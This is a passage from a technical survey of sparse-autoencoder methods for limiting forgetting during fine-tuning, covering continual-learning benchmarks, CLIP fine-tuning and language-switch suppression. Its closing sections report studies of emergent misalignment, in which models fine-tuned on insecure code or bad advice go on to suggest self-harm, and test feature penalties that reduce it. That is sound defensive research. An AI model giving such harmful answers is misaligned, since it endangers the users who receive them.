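Before training on a task, Ning and colleagues run the original model on the task's examples and record each feature's mean activation. They leave out padding and chat-format markers so that the means reflect the content. They then divide each mean by the largest one, which gives each feature a relevance $R_j$ between 0 and 1.

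A related feature might not fire on the sampled examples, so a second step spreads relevance to neighbours. Two features are neighbours if their decoder directions have a high cosine similarity. With $A$ as the matrix that averages over each feature's nearest neighbours, the mask is

$$M = \mathrm{clamp}(R + AR,\,0,\,1).$$

Suppose three features have mean activations of 8, 2 and 0, and each has the other two as neighbours with equal weight. Their relevance scores are 1, 0.25 and 0, and the average relevance of their neighbours is 0.125, 0.5 and 0.625. The mask values are therefore 1 (after clipping), 0.75 and 0.625. The third feature is mostly free to change even though it never fired on the new task.

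Dividing by the largest mean makes the mask sensitive to a single feature. If one feature has a mean activation of 100 and the task-specific features have means near 2, their relevance is about 0.02. The penalty then protects them almost fully, unless neighbouring features raise their relevance.

In June, Ning and colleagues also tried two alternatives to mean activation as the measure of relevance on TRACE, with one run each. Mean activation gave an AA of 0.545 (on a scale from 0 to 1), a measure of how strongly each feature affects the probability of the correct answer gave 0.542, and one based on Fisher information gave 0.510. They concluded that the exact measure matters less than working in SAE features. The results would also fit a method in which the mask itself matters little.

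### A budget and a floor

Let $\Delta f_i$ be the drift in feature $i$ between the original model and the current one, on the same token of the new task's text, and let $n$ be the number of features. Ning and colleagues want to minimise the task loss subject to two constraints on the average drift:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (1-M_i)\,\Delta f_i^2 \le \varepsilon_s, \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_i M_i\,|\Delta f_i| \ge \varepsilon_p.$$

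The first is a budget that limits how much the protected features, which have a low mask, can move. The second is a floor, a minimum amount of movement for the features the task uses. Ning and colleagues added the floor because a model that changes nothing would satisfy any budget. The task loss already discourages that outcome, though, and because the floor does not specify a direction, a feature that moves the wrong way also satisfies it.

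### From a constraint to a squared hinge

Ordinary gradient descent does not enforce constraints, so the method turns each one into a penalty. The budget requires the weighted drift on its left-hand side, $c$, to satisfy $c \le \varepsilon_s$, which holds exactly when $c + s = \varepsilon_s$ for some slack $s \ge 0$. The quadratic penalty method replaces this equation with a term $\beta(c+s-\varepsilon_s)^2$ added to the loss.

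It remains to choose $s$. If $c$ is within the budget, $s = \varepsilon_s - c$ makes the penalty zero. If $c$ is over the budget, any positive slack makes the penalty larger, so the best choice is $s = 0$. Both cases fit one expression, the squared hinge:

$$\beta\,\max(0,\;c-\varepsilon_s)^2.$$

With a budget of 0.3 and $\beta = 1$, a drift of 0.2 adds no penalty, a drift of 0.4 adds 0.01 and a drift of 0.5 adds 0.04. The penalty's slope is zero at the budget, so it only weakly discourages small excesses.

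Ning and colleagues apply the hinge to each token and then average, which is stricter than limiting the average drift. If two tokens drift by 0 and 0.4, their average drift of 0.2 is within the budget, but the second token still adds a penalty.

The floor needs another adjustment, because a few features could do all the moving and satisfy it on behalf of the rest. Each feature therefore gets a floor of its own, in proportion to its mask:

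$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{guide}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max\big(0,\;\varepsilon_p M_i - |\Delta f_i|\big)^2.$$

The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{task}} + \beta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{protect}} + \alpha\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{guide}}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{protect}}$ is the averaged hinge for the budget. In November, Ning and colleagues set each layer's budget at the 90th percentile of its drift during the first task, and its floor at the 25th percentile. They used $\beta = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 960$. The guide loss averages over 16,384 features, so a single feature that misses its floor by 0.1 adds only about 0.0006 to the total loss, even with $\alpha = 960$.

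In the June version, Ning and colleagues varied one setting at a time. The budget and its weight mattered most. AA peaked at a budget of 0.35 and was lower at 0.10, where the penalty restricted the model too much, and at 0.50, where it allowed too much drift. The floor and its weight had smaller effects, and raising either to 0.20 lowered AA. Ning and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit comes from limiting drift and that the floor adds a smaller improvement. But the June weights were 0.35 for the budget and 0.10 for the floor, so that ranking may not carry over to the November settings.

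### EWC as a special case

The same recipe produces EWC if drift is measured in weights instead of features. Let each weight have its own constraint, $|w_i - \bar{w}_i| \le \varepsilon_i$, where $\bar{w}_i$ is its value at the end of the old task, and let the strength of each penalty depend on the importance score $F_i$. The squared hinges then add up to

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\max\big(0,\;|w_i-\bar{w}_i|-\varepsilon_i\big)^2.$$

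Setting every $\varepsilon_i$ to zero gives exactly the EWC penalty, so EWC puts a budget of zero on every weight and has no floor. This result requires a separate constraint on each weight, because a single hinge on the total, like the one in $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{protect}}$, would give the square of EWC's sum when the budget is zero.

EWC penalises even the smallest movement of an important weight, whereas a hinge with a positive budget lets the model drift without penalty until the drift exceeds the budget.

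### What drift on new text leaves out

Like Learning without Forgetting, the data-free variant measures drift on the new task's inputs, which limits what it can protect. Suppose the model has learned to summarise council meetings and now trains on arithmetic. A feature for council proceedings is inactive on arithmetic problems in both the original and the current model, so its measured drift is zero even if training changes how it responds to meeting transcripts. The penalty for this feature is nonzero only if it activates during arithmetic.

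The penalty may not protect features that two tasks share. A feature that is active on almost any text tends to have a high mean activation and therefore a high mask, so the penalty leaves it free even though the old task also depends on it. The masks from earlier tasks do not correct this, because the loss for a new task contains only that task's mask.

Drift is measured relative to the original model, so a change learned for an earlier task counts as drift whenever it appears on the new task's text. The penalty can then push the model to undo a change it is supposed to keep.

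The guide loss has a related gap. Gemma Scope's SAEs use JumpReLU encoders, which give no gradient to a feature well below its threshold. A feature may have a high mask for the task as a whole but be inactive on most tokens. On those tokens its activation is below its floor, but the guide loss provides no gradient to raise it.

### The replay variant is a dense penalty

The replay variant avoids the first of these problems by storing 200 sequences from each old task, or 4 per cent of the training data on TRACE. The model also processes four stored sequences at every step. The variant keeps the guide loss on the new task, but only at layer 31, and replaces the protect loss with a limit on drift on the stored sequences at the same layer.

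This limit applies to pre-activations, and each feature has its own. The encoder's bias cancels when the hidden state drifts by $\Delta h$, so with $e_i$ again as the encoder's direction for feature $i$, the constraints are

$$|e_i\cdot\Delta h| \le \kappa\,\sigma_i \qquad \text{for every feature } i.$$

Here $\sigma_i$ measures how much the feature's pre-activation usually varies, and Ning and colleagues set $\kappa = 1$. A change within this tolerance is not penalised. Ning and colleagues also cap the whole penalty at half the task loss so that the model can still learn the task.

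These constraints don't depend on which features are active. A pre-activation is an affine function of the hidden state, so each constraint limits how far the hidden state can drift along one fixed direction. In the earlier example with three directions 120 degrees apart, adding 0.4 of feature 2 changed the pre-activations by −0.2, 0.4 and −0.2. With a tolerance of 0.3 for each feature, only feature 2 violates its constraint, even though it was inactive on the stored input and would have been left free under the selectivity argument.

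The protective part of the replay variant is therefore a reweighted penalty on the dense hidden state, with a tolerance for each feature, and does not rely on sparsity. The SAE still provides the directions, which may be good ones, but a dense method could serve the same purpose using, for example, the principal components of the hidden states and a tolerance of one standard deviation along each.

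*Sparse Autoencoders Can Induce Local Geometry for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (Faber, Filus and Pawela, 2026) proves a related result for penalties on feature activations. While the set of active features stays the same, such a penalty is exactly the input-dependent penalty on dense drift described earlier. A penalty on pre-activations counts every encoder direction on every input, so it loses even this local selectivity.

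Ning and colleagues did not run the same loss on raw hidden states for either variant, and their separability and collateral tests can't replace that comparison.

### The biomedical sequence

Ning and colleagues tested both variants on TRACE and on MedCL. MedCL is a sequence of ten biomedical datasets from *MedCL-Bench* by Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), who had in mind models that several hospitals update in turn without sharing patient records. The datasets cover question answering, fact checking, document classification, topics in the COVID-19 literature, and relations between genes, drugs and diseases. Each has at most 1,000 training and 500 test examples.

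Zeng and colleagues trained T5-base, a model with 222 million parameters, on the datasets in eight different orders. The order had a large effect. Plain fine-tuning finished with an AA between 19.4 and 36.2 out of 100, and EWC between 41.3 and 56.2. Replaying five stored examples per task gave between 58.1 and 63.6, while training on all ten tasks together gave about 76. Zeng and colleagues warn that conclusions from a single order can be unreliable, and Ning and colleagues used one order.

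They also changed the scoring to count the label with the highest probability as the model's answer, instead of having the model write one. This removes failures caused only by how the model words its answer.

### O-LoRA as a rival

The strongest competitor on TRACE was O-LoRA, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*. It trains a new low-rank correction for every task and freezes the earlier ones. An extra loss term, the sum of squared dot products between the new correction's directions and those of all earlier corrections, pushes the tasks into separate subspaces. The method stores no old data and does not need inputs to be labelled by task.

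Ning and colleagues class O-LoRA as architectural because each task has its own parameters, and they count the growing set of corrections as a drawback when the model is in use. But the corrections can be added into the base weights after training, as the original paper points out, so the final model need not be larger. In the November runs each correction had rank 32, so eight of them have a combined rank of 256, the same as the single correction that the other methods kept retraining.

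O-LoRA had done much worse elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues list an AA of 42.8 for it on TRACE with LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, about the same as EWC. It scored between 35.1 and 47.6 in the eight biomedical orders of Zeng and colleagues, well below replay.

### Results

The two Gemma columns below give average accuracy over three random seeds. The Llama-3.1 8B column gives accuracy for one seed, for which Ning and colleagues report scores on every task.

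| Method | Old data kept | TRACE, Gemma-2 9B | TRACE, Llama-3.1 8B | MedCL, Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O-LoRA | None | 0.627 | 0.596 | 0.509 |
| SAE-FD | Inputs and hidden states | 0.565 | 0.587 | 0.519 |
| Replay variant | 200 sequences per task | 0.559 | 0.602 | 0.620 |
| Example replay | 10% | 0.542 | – | – |
| Data-free variant | None | 0.539 | 0.568 | 0.501 |
| Example replay | 2% | 0.534 | – | – |
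| EWC | None | 0.524 | 0.564 | 0.477 |
| Unprotected | None | 0.379 | 0.561 | 0.482 |

On TRACE with Gemma, every method in the table did much better than unprotected training. The data-free variant raised the score by 0.16 and did about as well as replaying old examples, without storing any.

In a single run, the replay variant had a BWT of −0.002 and an average score of 0.569 just after learning each task. A single unprotected run with another seed had a BWT of −0.214 and an average of 0.560. The penalty therefore prevented almost all of the forgetting by the end of the sequence and did not noticeably hinder learning.

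However, the scores at the end of the sequence don't show how far performance dropped along the way. In the same protected run, the score on meeting summaries fell from 0.649 to 0.439 after the first arithmetic set and returned to 0.630 only after the German news task. Without protection, it fell to zero after the second arithmetic set, then recovered to 0.482. The arithmetic tasks ask for a bare number and the German task for running text, so the model had probably learned to answer briefly. If the sequence had ended with arithmetic, both runs would have looked worse, and the unprotected one much worse.

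### Which differences are secure

SAE-FD leads the replay variant by 0.6 points on TRACE with Gemma, but chance alone can produce a larger gap. The replay variant scored 0.567 with one of its three seeds, so the other two must have averaged about 0.554, which makes its standard deviation across seeds at least 0.7 points.

The data-free variant's 1.5-point lead over EWC is also too small to show which is better. In June, the 95 per cent interval for the data-free variant was about 1.6 points either way, and it reflected only the uncertainty from the choice of test examples. On validation data with one seed, EWC was slightly ahead, with 0.554 against 0.549.

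The near-tie hides large differences on individual tasks:

| Task | Data-free variant | EWC |
|---|---|---|
| C-STANCE | 0.465 | 0.342 |
| FOMC | 0.700 | 0.391 |
| MeetingBank | 0.523 | 0.662 |
| Py150 | 0.541 | 0.564 |
| ScienceQA | 0.861 | 0.879 |
| NumGLUE-cm | 0.346 | 0.580 |
| NumGLUE-ds | 0.692 | 0.578 |
| 20Minuten | 0.189 | 0.194 |

The data-free variant did far better on the central bank texts, and EWC did far better on meeting summaries and the first arithmetic set. A different mix of tasks could reverse the overall order.

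O-LoRA's lead of 6.2 points over SAE-FD is much larger, but half of it comes from NumGLUE-cm, where O-LoRA scored 0.704 and SAE-FD 0.449. That test appears to have only 81 questions here too. Without it, O-LoRA would still lead by about 3.4 points.

On Llama-3.1 8B there was little forgetting to prevent. Unprotected training finished at 0.561, and the data-free variant and EWC were within a point of it. The replay variant gained 4.1 points and SAE-FD gained 2.6. Llama is also a less favourable test of SAE methods because its public SAEs fit poorly.

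### Where the biomedical lead comes from

The largest gap between the two SAE methods that store data is on MedCL, where the replay variant leads SAE-FD by 10.1 points. More than 60 per cent of this gap comes from PubHealth, where the model labels health claims as true, false, mixed or unproven. The replay variant scored 0.862 on it and SAE-FD scored 0.231, roughly what random guessing would give. Most of the rest comes from SciFact, another fact-checking set, where the replay variant scored 0.729 and SAE-FD scored 0.498. Without these two datasets, the lead would be 1.9 points.

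Every other method also scored between 0.18 and 0.27 on PubHealth. On SciFact, five of the seven methods scored 0.498 or 0.499, which suggests that they gave the same answer almost every time. In June, Ning and colleagues described a similar problem, where later tasks overwrite the labels the model expects, and noted that protecting internal features does not by itself prevent it. The replay variant may have kept the model using the right labels on these two datasets, while SAE-FD may not have, even though it also stores old inputs.

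The November results for MedCL don't include a run that only replayed old examples, which would help to explain the difference. In June, replaying 10 per cent of the old data raised AA on MedCL by 17.6 points, from 0.390 to 0.566, compared with the replay variant's gain of 13.8 points in November. The amount of stored data may matter too. If Ning and colleagues kept the benchmark's cap of 1,000 training examples, 200 sequences are a fifth or more of each old dataset.

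The data-free variant gained only 1.9 points over unprotected training on MedCL, although hospitals that cannot share records are the clearest case for such a method. GAD, a set of questions about links between genes and diseases, does not help distinguish the methods. All seven scored 0.510 or 0.511 on it, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing between its two possible answers.

The results also changed a great deal between the June and November versions of the paper. On MedCL, the score for unprotected training rose from 0.390 to 0.482, while O-LoRA's fell from 0.626 to 0.509. O-LoRA was well ahead of every other method in June but behind SAE-FD in November. Shifts this large from changes in set-up are a reason to be cautious about gaps of a few points.

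### How much tuning changed the comparison

EWC's results show how much a baseline can depend on its settings. In June it scored 0.447 on TRACE with Gemma, 9.8 points behind the data-free variant. It caused almost no forgetting, but its average score just after learning a task was only 0.453, compared with 0.569 for unprotected training. Ning and colleagues attributed this to weight-space protection itself rather than to a failure of calibration.

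For the November version they selected $\lambda$ on validation data, and EWC's test score rose to 0.524, so most of the June gap did come from the strength of the penalty. They repeated the sweep on Llama with one seed:

| $\lambda$ | Validation AA on Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.504 |
| $10^2$ | 0.526 |
| $10^3$ | 0.483 |
| $3\times10^3$ | 0.441 |

Scores at the best and worst values differ by 8.5 points, several times the gap between EWC and the data-free variant on either model. On MedCL, EWC used the value chosen for TRACE, so a different value might have scored higher there.

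The guide weight of the data-free variant was also chosen using validation data. Other baselines were tuned less. SI, MAS and ELLA, three further penalties on weights or weight updates, scored 0.509, 0.495 and 0.421 on TRACE with Gemma, but they ran with standard settings or with EWC's $\lambda$, so their rankings are weak evidence of how well they could do.

Ning and colleagues reran SAE-FD with the published weight limits and target share of 0.15, although 0.35 had worked better on LLaMA-2. They also trained a much larger correction than the original, with rank 256 in all the linear layers. SAE-FD matched the replay variant on TRACE without being tuned for the new model, so tuning might improve its results.

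### Time and storage

In June, Ning and colleagues timed each method on a single GPU. A training step took 1.70 seconds without protection, 1.80 with EWC and 1.88 with the data-free variant. The last figure is an average, because that variant applied its penalty only at every fifth step. Each of those steps must have taken about 0.9 seconds longer than an ordinary one, since the original model also has to process the batch. Applying the penalty at every step would make training take roughly 50 per cent longer.

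Preparing the mask took 37 seconds per task, compared with 270 seconds for EWC's importance scores. EWC also added about 7 GB to peak memory, while the SAEs added 1.7 GB. Moving EWC's stored values off the GPU saved that memory but raised the time per step to 5.42 seconds.

The clearest advantage of the data-free variant is storage. A mask has 16,384 four-byte entries for each of three layers, so it takes 197 KB per task, compared with 6.5 GB for EWC. EWC's total need not grow with the number of tasks, though, because the quadratic penalties from several tasks sum to one quadratic penalty. EWC's storage also depends on the size of the trained correction, and at rank 8 on the same layers it would be only about 0.2 GB.

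## Preserving pretrained abilities by limiting which features may change

The experiments with SAE-FD and the budget method measured how well a model retains recently learned tasks, not how well it retains the abilities it had before the first task. Faber and colleagues (October 2026) started from pretrained image models, but they too measured forgetting on sequences of new classification tasks.

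Other researchers fine-tune a pretrained model once, on one dataset, and restrict which of its features may change. They then test the model on inputs that were not in the dataset.

### SAE-FT and the CLIP image model

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. It learned from captioned images to produce similar vectors for matching images and captions, and dissimilar vectors for mismatched ones. CLIP can therefore classify images without further training (zero-shot classification). A user encodes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a fire truck", and picks the class whose vector is most similar to the image's.

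Fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, raises its accuracy there from 68.3 to 81.3 per cent. But its accuracy on ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet objects in other artistic styles, falls from 77.7 to 71.3 per cent. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, SAE-FT, that aims to improve accuracy on ImageNet without this drop. SAE-FT is unrelated to SAE-FD.

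The method trains a TopK SAE on the vectors that the original image encoder produces for the ImageNet training images. Each vector has 512 entries. The SAE has 2,048 features, exactly 16 of which are active on any image. During fine-tuning, the frozen SAE encodes the vectors that the original and current encoders produce for the same training image. The method needs no pretraining data and does not change the text encoder.

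### Keeping changes within the dictionary

Let $\Delta h$ be the drift in the image vector and $\Delta f$ the drift in the feature activations. The residual penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{resid}} = \lVert \Delta h - W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\Delta f\rVert_2^2.$$

If fine-tuning adds one unit of the "ladder" direction to the vector and the ladder feature's activation rises by one, the two terms cancel and the penalty is zero. If fine-tuning adds one unit of a direction that changes no feature's activation, the penalty is one.

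Morelli and colleagues describe this as keeping changes within the span of the dictionary. But 2,048 directions in a space of 512 dimensions will normally span all of it, so the span alone rules nothing out. Writing $\hat{h}$ for the SAE's reconstruction, and rearranging, gives a clearer picture:

$$\Delta h - W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\Delta f = (h^{\mathrm{now}}-\hat{h}^{\mathrm{now}}) - (h^{\mathrm{old}}-\hat{h}^{\mathrm{old}}).$$

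SAE-FT includes a dense penalty on changes to the SAE's reconstruction error, the part of the vector that the features do not describe. This error makes up 22 per cent of the variance in the original model.

### Changing few features or adding none

The residual penalty lets any feature change as long as the SAE registers the change. Morelli and colleagues tried two ways of limiting which features do. The sparse-change penalty adds up the absolute changes in all the activations:

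$$\lVert\Delta f\rVert_1 = \sum_k |f_k^{\mathrm{now}} - f_k^{\mathrm{old}}|.$$

The feature-addition penalty covers only the features that were inactive on that image before fine-tuning. With $n$ features in the dictionary, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k:\,f_k^{\mathrm{old}}=0} |f_k^{\mathrm{now}}|.$$

Morelli and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a fire truck that the original model misclassifies as a pickup truck. SAE-FT should amplify a feature that distinguishes the two classes, such as "ladder", and reduce one that they share, such as "red paint".

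A class's score is the dot product of its vector with the image vector, so each active feature contributes its activation times a fixed weight for that class. In an invented example, one unit of ladder adds 0.4 to the fire truck score and 0.1 to the pickup score, and one unit of red paint adds 0.2 and 0.3. With activations of 1 for ladder and 4 for red paint, fire truck scores 1.2 and pickup scores 1.3, so the model predicts pickup. If fine-tuning raises ladder to 3 and lowers red paint to 2, the scores become 1.6 and 0.9, and the prediction changes to fire truck.

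The sparse-change penalty for this correction is 4, because each of the two features moved by 2. The feature-addition penalty is zero, because both were already active.

Suppose the encoder keeps only two features ($K = 2$) and fine-tuning instead gives a new "siren" feature an activation of 3. It displaces the "ladder" feature, which had an activation of 1. The sparse-change penalty is again 4, but the feature-addition penalty is 3, leaving out the factor $1/n$. Only the feature-addition penalty favours reweighting existing features over replacing them.

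This penalty protects old features because the encoder is TopK. With a ReLU encoder, the ladder feature could switch off without any penalty, because nothing would have to replace it. A TopK encoder always keeps $K$ features, so when one drops out, another takes its place and is penalised if it is new. The penalty falls to zero only when the same $K$ features are active as before.

However, it does not protect how strongly those features activate. The ladder feature's activation could fall from 1 to 0.1 without penalty as long as it stayed among the top $K$, and this kind of weakening was the main form of damage that Masip and colleagues saw in their vision transformer.

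Unlike the magnitude loss in SAE-FD, which holds only active features in place, SAE-FT holds inactive features at zero and lets active ones change. This is closer to the data-free method of Ning and colleagues, which frees the features that the new task uses. However, that method builds one mask for a whole task, while SAE-FT chooses which features may change for each image.

### Results on ImageNet, shifted images and CIFAR

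The table shows accuracy for ViT-B/16, the smaller of two CLIP models that Morelli and colleagues tested. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, and ImageNet-V2 is a newer test set made to resemble the original ImageNet test set.

| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-V2 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
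| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 77.7 | 50.0 | 48.3 | 61.9 | 90.8 | 68.2 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 81.3 | 71.3 | 44.5 | 49.1 | 71.7 | 87.7 | 63.6 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 71.4 | 48.5 | 49.8 | 72.7 | 90.0 | 64.2 |
| CAR-FT | 81.9 | 75.6 | 50.0 | 51.5 | 72.8 | 89.7 | 65.9 |
| CaRot | 83.1 | 76.2 | 51.3 | 51.9 | 74.3 | 91.1 | 66.7 |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7 | 78.7 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 72.8 | 91.2 | 69.6 |
| StarFT | 82.9 | 77.7 | 53.7 | 52.5 | 73.8 | 91.4 | 69.0 |
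| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 78.5 | 52.6 | 53.4 | 73.9 | 91.9 | 71.2 |

SAE-FT gained 14.6 points on ImageNet and scored above the zero-shot model on every benchmark. Plain fine-tuning lost between 3 and 7 points on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and both CIFAR datasets.

CIFAR tests retention more directly, because these models were not trained on it. The fine-tuned image encoder is used with the original text vectors for the class names, so accuracy stays high only if the encoder's outputs still match those vectors. ImageNet-V2 is a poor test of retention because it resembles the training data so closely that even plain fine-tuning raises accuracy on it by almost 10 points.

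SAE-FT scored only slightly higher than the best competing methods on the four shifted versions of ImageNet, averaging 64.6 against 64.4 for both WiSE-FT and StarFT. A plain squared penalty on drift in the image vector scored 64.5. WiSE-FT averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, while StarFT fine-tunes both encoders and requires text from a language model. The 0.2-point lead is no evidence that SAE-FT is better, because Morelli and colleagues took the competing methods' scores from earlier papers, and varying the strength of their own penalty moved SAE-FT's average between 64.3 and 64.7. The 1.6-point lead over WiSE-FT on CIFAR-100 is more substantial, since SAE-FT's standard deviation over three runs was 0.4.

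SAE-FT also outperformed plain fine-tuning on other models. On the larger ViT-L/14, plain fine-tuning lowered the average on shifted images from 72.0 to 65.2, while SAE-FT raised it to 76.0 and StarFT to 76.2. On SigLIP2, a related image and text model, plain fine-tuning lowered the average from 71.8 to 60.5, while SAE-FT raised it to 73.0 and WiSE-FT to 72.8.

The results depend heavily on the dictionary. With 32 active features per image instead of 16, accuracy on ImageNet-R fell from 78.5 to 72.0, almost as low as with plain fine-tuning. Halving or doubling the dictionary size lowered accuracy to 76.0. Morelli and colleagues did not adjust the penalty for the new dictionaries, which may account for some of the loss. Even so, someone who applies the method to a new model can't assume that any reasonable SAE will work.

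### Did the features stay the same?

The feature-addition penalty discourages new features but doesn't forbid them. Morelli and colleagues write that it effectively locks the set of active features, but they measured an overlap of 0.78 between the features active before and after fine-tuning. This means that between two and four of the 16 active features on a typical image changed, depending on how the overlap is counted.

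The remaining features changed in weight. The entropy of the activations, which is highest when all active features are equally strong, fell from 2.63 to 2.36, equivalent to going from about 14 equally strong features to 11. The active features also pointed more toward the correct class, as their average weighted cosine rose from 0.058 before fine-tuning to 0.086 after.

One test image shows a pirate ship that the original model classified as a schooner. Before fine-tuning, a schooner feature had the highest activation and a pirate-ship feature had the second highest. SAE-FT kept both features but reversed their order. The fire-truck illustration shows the same pattern, though single images can't show how often this reordering explains a corrected answer.

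The added computing time is small. Collecting the image vectors and training the SAE took about 70 minutes on one GPU, compared with about 18 hours for ten passes over ImageNet.

### Suppressing unwanted languages

Fine-tuning can also strengthen a feature in the wrong context. For example, multilingual models sometimes insert Chinese characters into an Arabic answer. *SASFT* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reduces such switches by penalising language-specific features during fine-tuning.

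The features specific to a language are those whose mean activation on that language most exceeds their mean activation on other languages. The pre-activation of the Chinese feature rose in the tokens just before an unwanted switch to Chinese. Subtracting that feature's direction from the hidden state made switches less common, while subtracting an English feature's direction had little effect, which suggests that the Chinese feature helps cause the switch. But the intervention has to run whenever the model generates text, and a large one can harm other abilities.

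SASFT trains the model to keep the feature low by itself. As *Qwen-Scope* (2026) explains, ordinary fine-tuning rewards a model for matching the example answers but gives no explicit signal against switching language. For an unwanted language $L$, SASFT adds the penalty

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reduce}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\in S_L}\max(0,\;p_k-\alpha_{k,j})\Big],$$

where the average runs over training text in every language $j$ other than $L$. Here $S_L$ is the set of features specific to $L$, $p_k$ is a feature's pre-activation, and $\alpha_{k,j}$ is its usual average in language $j$, which Deng and colleagues estimate in advance.

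Suppose the Chinese feature's pre-activation averages −2 on Thai text, so the ceiling is −2. A Thai token with a pre-activation of −3 adds no penalty, one at −1 adds 1, and one at 0.5 adds 2.5. With a ceiling of zero, only the last token would be penalised, by 0.5. On Gemma-2 2B with the larger training set, switches to Russian rose from 0.57 to 0.90 per cent of responses with a ceiling of zero, but fell to 0.22 per cent with the usual ceiling, set at the average.

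This penalty sets a fixed upper limit on the values of a few features and leaves everything else unconstrained. Unlike the penalties above, it doesn't compare the current model with a frozen copy on the same input. In the main experiments, Deng and colleagues applied it to two features in each of the last two layers.

The SASFT experiments used five models without earlier chat training: Gemma-2 2B and 9B, Llama-3.1 8B, and Qwen3 1.7B and 8B. Each model was fine-tuned on two amounts of data for each of three unwanted languages (Chinese, Russian and Korean), giving 30 comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning. SASFT cut the rate of switches into the unwanted language by more than half in 23 of them. Across all 30, the reductions ranged from 19 to 100 per cent.

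The switches were already rare without SASFT. The highest rate was 3.45 per cent of responses, for Korean on Gemma-2 2B, and SASFT lowered it to 0.73 per cent. The lowest rate was 0.05 per cent, or about 14 of 27,568 responses, so the percentage reduction there is based on very few cases.

In all 30 comparisons, SASFT also beat a simpler method that penalises the probability of tokens from the unwanted language. Reinforcement learning with a reward for using the right language was less consistent. It did slightly better than SASFT twice but more than doubled the rate of Korean switches in one Llama run.

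### What SASFT's benchmark scores measure

Deng and colleagues write that SASFT preserves performance on six multilingual benchmarks, but they report results for seven. The scores in the table are averages over the five models, which were trained on the smaller Chinese dataset.

| Benchmark | Ability | Ordinary fine-tuning | SASFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 38.8 | 39.5 |
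| HumanEval | Writing code | 89.2 | 90.8 |
| Flores | Translation | 25.9 | 25.8 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation | 33.3 | 32.7 |
| LogiQA | Logical reasoning | 33.9 | 33.2 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 22.1 | 22.3 |
| MGSM | School mathematics | 33.5 | 33.0 |

Of the 35 individual scores, 19 rose and 15 fell. The largest gain was 4.1 points, the largest loss was 2.9, and the average change was a gain of 0.1. The penalty therefore did little or no additional harm.

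However, both columns report scores from after fine-tuning, so the table can't show how much of its pretrained ability either model kept. Some scores also had little room to fall. Gemma-2 2B scored 25 on HellaSwag, the score expected from guessing among four continuations.

### Removing a concept while the model learns

A penalty raises the loss when a model uses a feature. One can instead remove the feature's contribution from the hidden state during fine-tuning. *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (Casademunt, Juang et al., 2025) does this with SAE features that represent an unwanted concept.

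The technique is for cases where two rules fit the training data equally well. If a person's gender always predicts the right answer in the training examples, a model may learn to rely on gender instead of the intended property. With the gender features removed, relying on them no longer reduces the training loss, so the model has to find another rule.

The second task combined two multiple-choice questions, and the model had to answer only the intended one. The technique produced this behaviour in 10 of 16 versions of the task. *Steering Fine Tuning with Targeted Concept Ablation*, another abstract of the work, reports 13 successes in 17 cases across both tasks, well above the result of removing random features. These counts measure which rule the model learned from the new data, not whether it kept its older abilities.

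### Blocking harmful generalisation

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) describes a model that was trained on insecure code and then suggested self-harm in reply to an everyday lifestyle question. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, try to prevent it by penalising 20 SAE features. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice until it became misaligned, then compared its features at layer 20 with those of the original model on 44 prompts. They selected the features in three steps:

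1. They took the 250 features whose average activation rose most and the 250 whose average activation fell most.
2. They added each feature's direction to the original model to see whether it caused misalignment, and steered the misaligned model the other way to see whether that repaired it. About 80 features at most passed this screen.
3. They tested these at several strengths, allowing at most 10 per cent of answers to become incoherent, and kept the 20 with the most effect.

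They then fine-tuned the original model again with a one-sided penalty. If $K^+$ contains the selected features that rose with misalignment and $K^-$ those that fell, the penalty for one token is

$$\sum_{k\in K^+}\max(0,\;f_k^{\mathrm{now}}-f_k^{\mathrm{old}})^2 + \sum_{k\in K^-}\max(0,\;f_k^{\mathrm{old}}-f_k^{\mathrm{now}})^2.$$

If a feature in $K^+$ has an activation of 0.5 in the original model, raising it to 0.8 adds 0.09, and lowering it to 0.2 adds nothing.

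The test is demanding because the model should still learn to give bad financial advice without becoming harmful elsewhere. Two other language models graded its answers to 29 prompts that were not used to choose the features. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40 per cent. A moderate penalty reduced this share to 21 per cent with almost no loss of coherence. A penalty 100 times as strong reduced it to 2.8 per cent, but made 12 per cent of answers incoherent.

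Part of that problem came from the later layers, which the penalty does not constrain. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze all layers after layer 20, misalignment fell from 38 to 3 per cent and coherence stayed near its usual level.

The features from the financial data also worked for six other datasets, five of bad advice and one of vulnerable code. On average, the penalty reduced misalignment by 93 per cent. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the intended task fell by 4.1 per cent. Penalising 20 random features had no such effect.

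### Why misalignment came back

All these results come from one pass over the training data. With more passes, misalignment gradually returned even under a strong penalty.

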